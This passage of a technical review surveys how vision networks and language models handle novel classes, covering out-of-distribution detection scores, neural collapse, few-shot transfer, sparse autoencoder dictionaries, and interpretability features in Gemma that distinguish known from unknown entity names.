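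The toy network from the first section shows that the residual can distinguish inputs with the same class probability and energy score. Suppose members of class A typically have the features (4, 1, 0, 1), and a novel input has (4, 0, 1, 0). The network gives A a probability of 0.94 in both cases, and the energy scores are the same. But the residuals are (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 0), which are at right angles, so the cosine for the novel input is 0.

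The residual contains only what the classifier discards for the predicted class, although Yang, Kim and Bahk describe it as everything the classifier discards. In the example, the residual for A includes the second and third features, which classes B and C use.

CORE reached an average AUROC of 0.849 across five networks, each tested on eight novel datasets. Energy alone reached 0.806, the residual alone 0.813 and the best of 16 other scores 0.836. About 13 images per class were enough to estimate the directions for ImageNet.

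The averages hide a weakness on the novel classes most similar to the training classes. The table compares energy and CORE on all eight novel datasets and on one that is especially close to the training data. This close dataset is CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 networks and the hard set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark for the ImageNet networks.

| Network | Known classes | Energy, all eight | CORE, all eight | Energy, close set | CORE, close set |
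|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.821 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| WideResNet-40-2 | CIFAR-100 | 0.772 | 0.808 | 0.787 | 0.769 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 0.820 | 0.867 | 0.703 | 0.676 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 0.793 | 0.843 | 0.715 | 0.701 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-1K | 0.840 | 0.907 | 0.791 | 0.831 |

CORE improved the average for every network, but on the close set it did worse than energy alone for four of the five. The overlap between the hard set and ImageNet-1K may distort the last three rows, but it cannot explain the results in the first two. Yang, Kim and Bahk acknowledge that very similar classes can share a residual direction, which they regard as a limit of any method that compares an image with its predicted class.

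CORE weakens one part of Li and colleagues' case, their argument that a detector cannot reliably identify the useful features without examples of the novel classes. CORE uses only known images, yet it recovers some information that the energy score misses, especially on NINCO, where the AUROC of Swin-B rose from 0.844 to 0.909. But with a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, CORE still accepted 59.2% of novel ones on average, compared with 66.3% for energy.

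CORE cannot recover a distinction that the last layer does not represent. If a dog's full feature vector lies among those of cats, its residual also lies among the cats' residuals.

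## New classes that form their own clusters

The dogs in the previous section mostly landed among the cats, but a new class can also form its own cluster. To show that a trained network already separates the new class, an experimenter has to freeze the network's weights first, because further training on the new pictures could create the cluster.

### Neural collapse

In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described a pattern in how classifiers arrange their known classes late in training. They named it neural collapse, and it has four parts:

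1. The feature vectors of each class shrink towards their average, the class mean.
2. The class means end up equally far from one another and as far apart as possible. Three means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.
3. The output layer's weight vector for each class lines up with the mean of that class.
4. The network therefore assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

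Neural collapse is not the same as assimilation, where a novel input lands among the members of a known class.

The training loss only pulls together images that share a label, so it doesn't directly make novel classes contract too. But features that respond to all horses alike, whatever their pose or background, might also respond to all zebras alike.

### Spread compared with distance

To test this, Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, compared the spread of two classes with the distance between them:

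V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2 · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two class means, and Var₁ and Var₂ are the average squared distances of each class's feature vectors from its mean. If both variances are 1 and the means are 4 apart, V is 2/32, or 0.0625. If both variances are 2 and the means are 2 apart, V is 4/8, or 0.5. A smaller V means the clusters are tighter relative to the gap between them. Neural collapse pushes the average V of the known classes towards zero.

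Galanti and colleagues proved that this tightness carries over to new classes under certain conditions. Their argument treats each class as a single data point. Just as a network that has fitted many randomly chosen images usually does well on the next random image, a network that forms tight clusters for many randomly chosen classes should form them for the next random class. The average V for new classes is at most the average V for the known ones plus a penalty. The penalty is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of known classes, so four times as many classes roughly halve it.

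The main condition is that the old and new classes come independently from the same distribution over classes. A network trained on a random half of the object classes in a photograph collection meets this condition for the other half, but not for handwritten letters. The proof also requires a minimum distance between any two class means.

A small V in turn limits the error of a simple classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class mean. With k new classes and n labelled examples of each, the error is at most:

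16 · (k − 1) · V · (1 + 1/n)

For two classes, five examples and a V of 0.0625, this gives a limit of 1.2, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The general result explains why tight clusters help, but it doesn't predict how well a real network will do. Galanti and colleagues also derived stricter limits for clusters with a regular shape.

They later described several assumptions of this analysis as unrealistic. In *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), they point out that with infinitely many possible classes and features of limited size, some class means must lie arbitrarily close together. The average V for new classes can then be infinite even if a classifier rarely makes mistakes. Their revised theorem bounds the classification error on new classes directly, instead of claiming that tightness carries over to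 them. It still assumes that old and new classes come from the same distribution.

### More training classes, tighter new clusters

Galanti and colleagues trained networks on 5 to 60 classes and measured V on classes held out from the same dataset. With more training classes, V rose for the training classes, which became harder to learn, and fell for the new ones. They also froze each network and fitted a new output layer to a few labelled images from five new classes at a time. This few-shot classifier became consistently more accurate as the number of training classes increased.

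The new clusters were still loose. On the new classes, V levelled off above 1, so an image was typically farther from its class mean than the class means were from each other. Such classes can still be separated if their variation is spread over many features. Suppose V is 1, the means are a distance d apart, and each class varies equally in 100 directions. The standard deviation in each direction is then d/10, so the halfway point between the means is five standard deviations from each.

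The table shows the few-shot accuracy of their best networks on five new classes, where guessing would give 20%.

| Dataset | Training classes | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 64 | 61.3% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-FS | 64 | 72.4% | 82.9% |
| FC-100 | 60 | 45.8% | 56.9% |

Comparing CIFAR-FS with FC-100 roughly tests the condition on the distribution of classes. Both consist of CIFAR-100 images and have about the same number of training classes, but CIFAR-FS splits the classes at random, while FC-100 keeps whole families of related classes out of training. With five examples, accuracy was 26 points lower on FC-100 than on CIFAR-FS. Part of the gap may instead arise because the new classes in FC-100 come from only four families and so resemble one another more.

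Tighter clusters for the known classes did not always come with tighter clusters for the new ones. Lower learning rates tended to reduce V on the known classes but raise it on the new ones, and few-shot accuracy generally fell. Galanti and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the training classes.

### The geometry of a thousand new concepts

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, tested a network trained on many more classes, a ResNet-50 trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K. They froze the network and gave it images from a thousand new classes in the larger ImageNet collection, such as coatis and numbats. For each pair of new classes, they averaged the feature vectors of a few labelled examples of each class to get its prototype, then assigned test images to the class with the nearer prototype.

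With five examples per class, average accuracy was 98.6%, slightly lower than for the classes the network was trained on. With one example, it was 92.0%. Guessing would give 50%, and the same procedure with five examples reached 66% on raw pixels and 56% on the features of an untrained network. Most of the structure that separated the new classes therefore came from training on the known ones.

These figures describe choices between two classes, and most random pairs are easy to tell apart, like a gorilla and a pizza. Matching an image to one of all the thousand prototypes would be harder. At an error rate of 1.4% per pair, an average of about 14 wrong prototypes would be closer to the image than the right one.

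Sorscher and colleagues predict the error from four properties of the two clouds of feature vectors. For test images from class a, they combine these into a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ½ · (S + B/m) / √(1/(D·m) + O_b/m + O_a)

- S, the signal, is the squared distance between the centres of the clouds divided by the variance of class a. If both classes have the same variance, S is 1/V.
- B, the bias, is the variance of class b divided by that of class a, minus 1. It is negative if class a is the more spread out of the two, which makes errors on class a more common.
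- D, the dimension, is the effective number of directions in which class a varies.
- O_a and O_b, the overlaps, measure how much each class varies along the line between the two centres.

Suppose that the bias and the overlaps are zero, the signal is 1, and m, the number of labelled examples per class, is also 1. The SNR is then half the square root of D, the number of directions in which the class varies, so it is 1 when D is 4 and 2 when D is 16. An SNR of 1 gives an error of 16%, and an SNR of 2 gives 2.3%.

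Variation in more directions helps because it makes a test image's random deviation less likely to line up with the example's. More examples reduce every source of error except O_a, which comes from the test images.

The predictions closely matched the measured errors, including in some cases where errors were much more common for one class than the other. For example, with two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, one-shot accuracy was 87% on pictures of one and 44% on pictures of the other. The four properties were largely similar for new and trained classes, though the trained classes had slightly more signal and slightly less overlap. As in Galanti and colleagues' experiments, training on more classes consistently improved performance on new ones.

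The same theory predicted few-shot errors from recordings of neurons in macaque visual cortex. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) used human brain scans and found that differences in accuracy between brain regions came mainly from the signal, whereas those between the layers of most artificial networks came mainly from the dimension.

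### Clusters without labels

All these few-shot tests use labels to find the new classes. Finding them in unlabelled images, a task called novel category discovery, is harder. Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2019), in *Learning to Discover Novel Visual Categories via Deep Transfer Clustering*, trained a ResNet-18 on five CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer), then gave it unlabelled images of dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks.

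In a two-dimensional map of the frozen features, the five new classes had no clear boundaries, but the features still contained a lot of information about them. Han and colleagues applied k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups around their averages. When they matched the five groups to the five classes as well as possible, 65.5% of the images were in the right group, compared with about 20% for random groups. In a sample of the network's initial groupings, most trucks were grouped with the ships.

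Han and colleagues then trained the network further on the unlabelled images:

1. Compress the features and use k-means to choose a starting centre for each group.
2. For each image, compute a probability of belonging to each group, which is higher for nearer centres.
3. Sharpen these probabilities by squaring them, dividing by the total probability of each group so that large groups do not absorb the rest, and rescaling them to add up to one. For two groups of equal size, 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31.
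4. Adjust the network and the centres to match the sharpened probabilities, then repeat from the second step.

This raised accuracy from 65.5% to 74.9%. Accuracy reached 87.5% when Han and colleagues also trained the network to give the same answer for an image and an altered copy, such as a mirror image. Sharpening strengthens groups that the frozen features already suggest, so it depends on those groups being reasonable to begin with. Training on altered copies teaches the network which changes to an image do not matter. The further training therefore partly creates the clear clusters seen at the end.

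### Does the number of training classes explain the difference?

The ResNet-50 with clear structure had learned a thousand classes, and the ResNet-18 with blurred structure had learned five. Han and colleagues' other datasets allow a rough check. The last column of the table gives the best result from any version of their method.

| Dataset | Known classes | New classes | Frozen features with k-means | After further training |
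|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 5 | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| House numbers | 5 | 5 | 42.6% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 | 10 | 66.2% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet | 882 | 30 | 71.9% | 78.3% |
| Omniglot | 964 | 20–47 per alphabet | 77.2% | 89.0% |

The networks trained on more known classes did better on the frozen features, even though there were more new classes to separate. Random grouping would be about 20% accurate with five classes but only about 3% with thirty. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, k-means reached 21.7% accuracy on the raw images. Training on 30 other alphabets therefore created most of the structure that separated the new characters.

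But the number of classes cannot be the whole explanation. CIFAR-10 and the house numbers have the same number of known and new classes, yet their results on frozen features differ by 23 points. The datasets also contain different images, and some were tested with different networks and training methods. The experiments by Galanti and colleagues and by Sorscher and colleagues are better evidence that the number of classes matters, because they varied it while keeping the source of images the same.

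How closely the new classes are related to the known ones matters too. Han and colleagues also ran k-means on the frozen features of a network trained on ImageNet. It reached 71.0% on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, but they had little success with the house numbers, which have little in common with ImageNet photographs. CIFAR-10 is a weak test of how the network handles new classes, since ImageNet contains many dogs, frogs, ships and trucks.

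Some of the apparent difference comes from the tests. Two clouds of points can touch and still lie almost entirely on opposite sides of a plane. A few labelled examples are enough to place that plane, but k-means may divide the points by something else, such as background colour. High few-shot accuracy therefore shows that the features separate the new classes, but not that the classes form visible clusters.

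### Good detection and good transfer pull apart

Tight clusters of known classes leave more empty space around them, which should make novel inputs easier to detect. But a network that has removed all variation within its known classes may have lost the features that separate new ones. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measured both effects in networks trained on a hundred ImageNet classes. Across the layers of VGG17, an older image network, a stronger collapse of the variation within classes was associated with better detection of novel inputs (a correlation of 0.77) and worse transfer to new classes (−0.60).

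Their remedy uses different layers for the two tasks. An extra loss term in the encoder, the main part of the network, pushes each feature vector away from its nearest neighbour to counter collapse. The projector, two layers added before the output, has fixed weights that encourage collapse. In the table, the detection error is the share of novel images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. The transfer error is the error of a new classifier trained on the features of labelled images from the new classes. Both errors are averages over eight datasets.

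| Network | Features | Detection error | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Ordinary network | 94.9% | 49.5% |
| VGG17 | Encoder | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary network | 97.4% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | Ordinary network | 90.2% | 52.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 90.9% | 52.6% |
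| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 83.2% | 63.5% |

In all three networks, the projector was better at detection and the encoder at transfer. Using the projector to detect novel images and the encoder to learn new classes gave lower error on both tasks than an ordinary network, though the gain in transfer was negligible for ViT-Tiny. The best detector still accepted 65.1% of the novel images as familiar.

Collapse may not be the only cause of these gains. In ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the projector was slightly less collapsed than the ordinary network on three of four measures, yet it was better at detection. In VGG17, changing how the encoder normalizes its activations lowered the transfer error from 52.0% to 41.9%, although it also weakened the collapse.

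These results do not necessarily contradict Galanti and colleagues' finding that collapse helps a network learn new classes. Harun and colleagues measured the collapse of the known classes, while few-shot learning benefits from tight clusters of the new ones. The tightness of known and new clusters can change in opposite directions, as it did at Galanti and colleagues' lower learning rates.

The two studies also used different kinds of new classes. Galanti and colleagues took theirs from the same dataset as the known classes and found that the last layer before the output worked better than the layer preceding it. Harun and colleagues took most of theirs from other datasets, such as flowers and aircraft, where the features that a collapsed layer discards may matter more.

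### Sorting known and new classes together

A set of unlabelled images usually includes both known and new classes. Generalized category discovery is the task of recognizing the images from known classes and grouping the rest into new classes. Recent methods are still much better at recognizing known classes than at grouping new ones.

*Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) studies a version of the problem in which new classes arrive over several sessions. On ImageNet-100, its method averaged 87.4% accuracy on old classes and 66.1% on new ones. A competing method, ToP, was more accurate on new classes (78.9%) but less accurate on old ones (82.6%). The paper's method had a wider gap between old and new classes on closely related bird species, with accuracies of 87.3% and 44.4% in the first session and 78.3% and 39.4% in the fifth.

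Most methods train the network on the unlabelled images, so their scores reflect both the structure the network already had and the structure it gained from this training. Zhang, Gu and colleagues separated the two in *Composing Novel Classes* (2024). They trained an encoder only on labelled images of the known classes, then froze it. They added a small layer that forms new features from weighted combinations of the existing ones, and trained this layer and a classifier on both the labelled and unlabelled images.

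The frozen encoder did about as well on new classes as SPTNet, a leading method that trains one encoder on labelled and unlabelled images together. Its accuracy was 64.5% on birds, compared with 65.1% for SPTNet, and 81.5% on ImageNet-100, compared with 81.4%. It was more accurate than SPTNet on cars (52.8% vs. 49.3%) but less accurate on CIFAR-100 (69.5% vs. 75.6%).

Zhang, Gu and colleagues conclude that only some features of new classes can be derived from those of known classes. Their full method first learns the derivable features with the encoder frozen, then trains the encoder further to learn the rest.

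A newer method, PACT, does little training while in use. According to *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery* (2026), it warms up once for about 30 seconds on each stream of images, then only passes the images through the network and compares or updates prototypes. After the warm-up, a batch of 128 CIFAR-100 images takes 60 milliseconds, compared with 920 to 1,771 for the other methods tested. On altered photographs of birds, PACT was the most accurate method on new classes with two of the pretrained networks tested, BioCLIP-2 and a large version of CLIP.

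Such pretrained networks make it hard to say what counts as a new class. The encoder in *Composing Novel Classes* started from DINO, a network trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, including images of the ImageNet-100 classes treated as new. BioCLIP-2 was trained on a very large collection of labelled pictures of living things, which probably included many of the bird species that the test treats as new.

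## Feature dictionaries tested on classes they were not fitted to

A network may be able to represent a new class by combining features it already has. If it has learned horses and tigers, for example, it might represent a zebra with its features for horse shape and stripes. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for such combinations. An SAE rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

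### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder of an SAE turns a feature vector z into a code a, which has one number for each of the M dictionary entries. Most of these numbers are zero. The decoder multiplies each entry by its number and adds up the results to rebuild the vector:

a = ReLU(W_e · z + b_e)

ẑ = W_d · a + b_d

The columns of W_d are the dictionary entries, each of which is a direction in feature space. The network stays frozen while the SAE learns its weights and biases by minimizing this loss:

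L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ · (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes with many or large nonzero numbers, and λ sets its weight. A Top-K SAE drops the second term and keeps only the k largest numbers in each code.

A dictionary usually has more entries than the feature vector has numbers, so there are several ways to write the same vector. With the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), for example, the vector (3, 4) is 3 times the first entry plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. Both codes are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training tends to create a separate entry for a direction that occurs often. If a class is missing from the SAE's training data, the SAE may have to build that class's vectors from entries learned for other things.

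A class can be missing from the SAE's training data even if the network itself was trained on that class. Several of the experiments below test this easier case.

### Which entries a novel image activates

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, fitted a Top-K SAE with 7,680 entries to a vision transformer's features for ImageNet-1K. For each known class, they defined the core features as the 5% of entries with the highest average activation. Classes shared almost no core features, apart from close relatives such as breeds of cat.

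They then looked at novel photographs from iNaturalist that the network had classified as flowerpots. These activated the core flowerpot features but hardly any of the core rose hip features. The activations were weaker and more evenly spread than for real flowerpots, which puts the response somewhere between assimilation and weak activation. Some overlap was to be expected, since the network would be unlikely to classify a photograph as a flowerpot without features that support that class.

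A novelty score based on this difference reached an AUROC of 0.790 on near novelty and 0.928 on far novelty. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which needs no dictionary, reached 0.801 and 0.926. The dictionary helps describe the response, but by this measure it does not detect novelty better than the relative Mahalanobis distance.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) asked what the active entries meant. A language model that accepts images described each entry based on the 25 known images that activated it most. The model then judged whether the descriptions of a test image's most active entries fitted that image. The descriptions fitted known images better than novel ones, especially in later layers.

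The descriptions also fitted less well when known classes changed in appearance, so a poor fit is not specific to new classes. The method may also miss entries that do carry over to new classes. If an entry responds to stripes but its top images all show tigers, the description might be "tigers", which is wrong for a zebra even if the entry responds to its stripes.

### A fish missing from the dictionary

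Neither study tested whether a combination of dictionary entries can pick out a novel class. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this for one class in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They define a concept as a set of examples. A dictionary entry also defines a set, the inputs that activate it, and several entries together define a smaller set, the inputs that activate all of them. For zebras, the entries might be one for horse shape and one for stripes.

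They distinguish three levels of success:

- A group detects a concept if its set includes every example of the concept, even if it includes other things too.
- It separates the concept if its set includes no other examples from the data.
- It approximates the concept if its set also excludes nearly all of the surrounding feature space, where there are no examples.

The difference between separation and approximation matters for novel classes because each entry in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, and that side extends without limit. A group of entries can therefore separate zebras from all the known animals and still respond to unfamiliar objects far from all of them.

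Zhang, Lin and colleagues score a group by its F1, which combines precision P, the share of selected examples that belong to the concept, with recall R, the share of the concept's examples that it selects:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

More dictionary entries can help because each adds a boundary. For an artificial concept surrounded by others, F1 rose from 0.405 with one entry to 0.887 with seven.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested an unseen class using Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and features from DINOv3, a large pretrained image network. They fitted SAEs to nine classes, leaving out the tench, a freshwater fish. They then added the tench back and chose the group of existing dictionary entries that best matched it.

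Features learned from other classes can identify part of a new class without covering all of it. A single entry of a Top-K SAE reached an F1 of 0.98 on tench when the training data included that class, and the best group of entries reached 0.80 when it didn't. For ReLU SAEs, excluding tench lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.74. The group that scored 0.74 had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61, so nearly everything it selected was a tench, but it missed 39% of the tench examples.

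This evidence comes from a single class, the tench, which was the easiest of the ten to separate from the rest with a linear classifier. The class was new only to the dictionary, since DINOv3 was trained on a huge collection of images that very probably included fish. Choosing the entries required labelled examples of the tench, so the result does not mean that the SAE would have revealed the new class without labels. The study also did not establish what the chosen entries respond to, which could be the water or an angler's hands.

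### Staying silent is different from representing

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested how well sets chosen for known concepts exclude unfamiliar inputs. For Imagenette, they generated artificial feature vectors outside the region the data occupied. When these vectors made up 20% of the points, only 2.2% of them fell inside those sets.

This looks like a good result, but a dictionary with no active entries for any unfamiliar input would do even better. It would exclude every tench and every zebra, and its code would be the same for both. Low activation can therefore help to reject a novel input, but it provides no description of it. (Some SAE features in language models do respond to unknown names, as the next section describes.)

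Excluding the artificial points also increased the error on known data, which rose from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.019 to 0.049 for Top-K SAEs as the selection gave those points more weight. The points lay in random directions, so they were probably easier to exclude than real objects that resemble a known class. Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that excluding unfamiliar inputs, recognizing known concepts and representing new ones need separate tests.

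### Losses in the dictionary and losses in the network

When an SAE misses part of a class, the information may still be present in the network. On Imagenette, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that a linear classifier on the original DINOv3 features reached an F1 of about 0.998, while the best groups of dictionary entries reached 0.897 for Top-K SAEs and 0.752 for ReLU SAEs.

The figure for the linear classifier may be too high because it comes from the same examples used to fit the classifier. The classifier could also use the labels to set a weight for every feature, whereas the SAE method used them only to choose entries. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain.

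A test on a language model, Gemma-2-2B, gives firmer evidence because it used held-out words and word fragments. A linear classifier identified their first letter from the model's activations with an accuracy of 0.958, but single dictionary entries rarely matched a letter. For each letter and each of 36 SAEs, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found the most specific entry that was active on at least 70% of the letter's examples. Only 5% of these entries were specific enough that at least 70% of the examples activating them started with the right letter. The entry for "b", for example, also responded to "getBean" and "listBox".

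The opposite case is the network from an earlier section that placed dogs among cats. If its features do not distinguish the two animals, no dictionary fitted to those features can either. So if an SAE gives dogs and cats the same code, the fault could be in the network or in the dictionary. A linear classifier trained on labelled dogs and cats, like the oracle in that section, can help to tell which.

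### Better accuracy on which kind of shift?

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) report that SAE features improve out-of-distribution generalization. They trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, using either a network's original features or its SAE features, and tested them on four other collections: new photographs (V2), pencil sketches, unusually difficult photographs (A) and artistic renditions (R). The table gives the accuracy in percent.

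| Network | Features | V2 | Sketches | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Original | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2 | SAE | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP | Original | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP | SAE | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |
| ResNet | Original | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 |
| ResNet | SAE | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 |

All four collections use ImageNet's labels, so they test covariate shift, not novel classes.

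Even for covariate shift, the SAE codes did better in only five of the twelve comparisons, and their average over the four collections was lower for all three networks. For DINOv2, that average fell from 67.6% to 66.7%, mainly because of the artistic renditions. Olson and colleagues suggest that the ResNet did worse because it was trained only on ImageNet and its features were less general.

They used images from novel classes only to measure how accurately the SAEs reconstructed the feature vectors. Accurate reconstruction does not show that the active entries describe the object. For example, the vector (3, 4) can be reconstructed from the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) without using the entry that points in the same direction as (3, 4).

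Olson and colleagues also found 90 SAE entries in a late layer of DINOv2 that each responded to every ImageNet class in some broader group, such as whales or woodwind instruments. An unfamiliar species of whale could plausibly activate the whale entry, but they measured the entries' responses only for known classes.

### New combinations of known concepts

Even if a dictionary contains every part of a new object, the encoder may fail to detect them when they appear together. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using artificial data whose true concepts they knew. Each activation vector was a sum of concept directions, weighted by how strongly each concept was present. There were more concepts than dimensions in the vector, which is called superposition.

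In their simplest example, the training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, and the test data contain 1 and 3 together. If concept 1 is horse shape, 2 is grass and 3 is stripes, the training data include horses on grass and tigers on grass, and the test is a zebra in front of a blank wall.

An encoder is a fixed function fitted to the combinations in its training data. Because horse shape always occurs with grass in that data, the encoder can detect it partly from signs of grass. It also never has to learn to detect horse shape when stripes are present.

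A small calculation shows how this can go wrong. Let the three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An encoder could estimate the strength of concept 1 as:

h₁ = max(0, y₁ + 0.58 · y₂)

This gives the right strength of concept 1 for every mixture of concepts 1 and 2, and correctly gives zero for every mixture of 2 and 3, so its training error is zero. But for a mixture of 1 and 3, it gives the strength of concept 1 minus that of concept 3. If concept 1 is horse shape with a strength of 0.8 and concept 3 is stripes with a strength of 0.6, the estimate for horse shape is 0.2.

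The alternative is to solve for the code afresh for each input. Given a dictionary W, the code is:

h* = the h that minimizes ½ · ‖y − W · h‖² + λ · (|h₁| + … + |h_M|)

In the example, strengths of 0.8, 0 and 0.6 rebuild the vector exactly, and so do 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The first code, which is the correct one, has the smaller sum (1.4 compared with 1.7), so the solution is close to it if strengths cannot be negative and λ is small. The calculation uses only the input and the dictionary, so it does not depend on which concepts occurred together in training.

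However, the method depends on a good dictionary. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied the true dictionary, a classifier using the resulting codes identified concept 1 in new combinations with about 0.97 accuracy, even with 10,000 concepts, so the activations contained the necessary information. But when they kept an SAE's own dictionary and replaced only its encoder, the codes were usually not much better, because many dictionary entries pointed in the wrong directions.

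The main exception was a Top-K SAE with 100 concepts. Its dictionary entries were close to the true directions, with an average cosine of 0.93. Solving afresh with these entries gave codes that correlated at about 0.87 with the true concepts in new combinations.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore think the main obstacle is learning the dictionary. A classical method that alternates between solving for the codes and updating the dictionary did well with up to 500 concepts. It reached an accuracy of about 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for a linear classifier on the raw activations. With 5,000 concepts, this method also failed to find the right directions.

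More training data helped the classical method but not the SAEs. With 100 concepts, the correlation between its codes and the true concepts rose from about 0.5 with 100 examples to 0.98 with 1,000. For Top-K and ReLU SAEs, the correlation levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 examples.

These tests used new combinations of concepts that were all present in training. If a new class has a part that the dictionary lacks, solving afresh cannot add it.

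It is also unclear how far the results carry over to real networks. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the classical method averaged 95.8%, against 94.6% for a Top-K SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. But these tasks used ordinary held-out text, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that holds out particular combinations of concepts.

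## Language models given invented names and new word relations

Language models respond weakly to unfamiliar names, but some of their dictionary entries, usually called features, are active mainly on names the model can recall nothing about. When a prompt puts familiar words into new relations, the model's activations come to reflect those relations without any change to its weights.

### Sorting names by what a model can recall

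In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied two open language models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the main tests on a third, Llama 3.1 8B. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from the public database Wikidata. They had the models complete statements about each one, such as where a player was born or who directed a film. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the other names.

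Next, they applied sparse autoencoders to the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each name. If f_known and f_unknown are the shares of known and unknown names on which a feature is active, its separation scores are:

s_known = f_known − f_unknown

s_unknown = f_unknown − f_known

For example, a feature that is active on 5% of known players and 85% of unknown ones has an unknown-name score of 0.80 for players. If it scores 0.70 for films, 0.40 for cities and 0.75 for songs, its lowest score is 0.40. Ferrando and colleagues ranked the features by their lowest score, so the top-ranked features had to work for all four types of name.

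In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The features that worked for all four types were also concentrated in the middle layers. The best known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the best unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

Labels based on recall are sometimes wrong, since a model can guess a fact about a city it has never encountered or fail on the facts tested for a city it does know. As a separate check, Ferrando and colleagues used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The table shows how often each model's best features were active on these titles.

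| Model | Unknown-name feature | Known-name feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but the unknown-name feature failed to activate on between a quarter and a half of the new songs. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the titles activated neither feature. A new song's title can be a common phrase or the same as an older song's, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of the titles may have appeared in the training data.

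### Strengthening the features

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question. They used chat-trained versions of the models, which sometimes decline to answer for lack of information. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation vector.

Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Altering the weights so that no part of the network could write to the feature's direction sharply reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

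The known-name feature had much less effect. Strengthening it made Gemma 2 2B invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously refused to discuss. But across the 100 questions, Gemma's refusals fell only slightly, and Llama 3.1 8B's did not fall.

Steering can also have erratic effects. The unmodified Gemma 2 2B answered Berlin when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, although it had no reliable facts about him. It declined to answer when the unknown-name feature was added at strengths of 200 to 400, called him a professional soccer player at 500, and declined again at 600.

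The dictionaries came from the base models, before any chat training. A base model is trained to continue text, which rarely involves refusing, so the unknown-name feature probably did not start out as a signal to refuse. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training used a distinction the model already had.

The features also affect how the model looks up facts. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads, components that move information between tokens, carry facts from the end of a name to the place where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head promotes the words "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. These heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names, and strengthening the known-name feature increased it.

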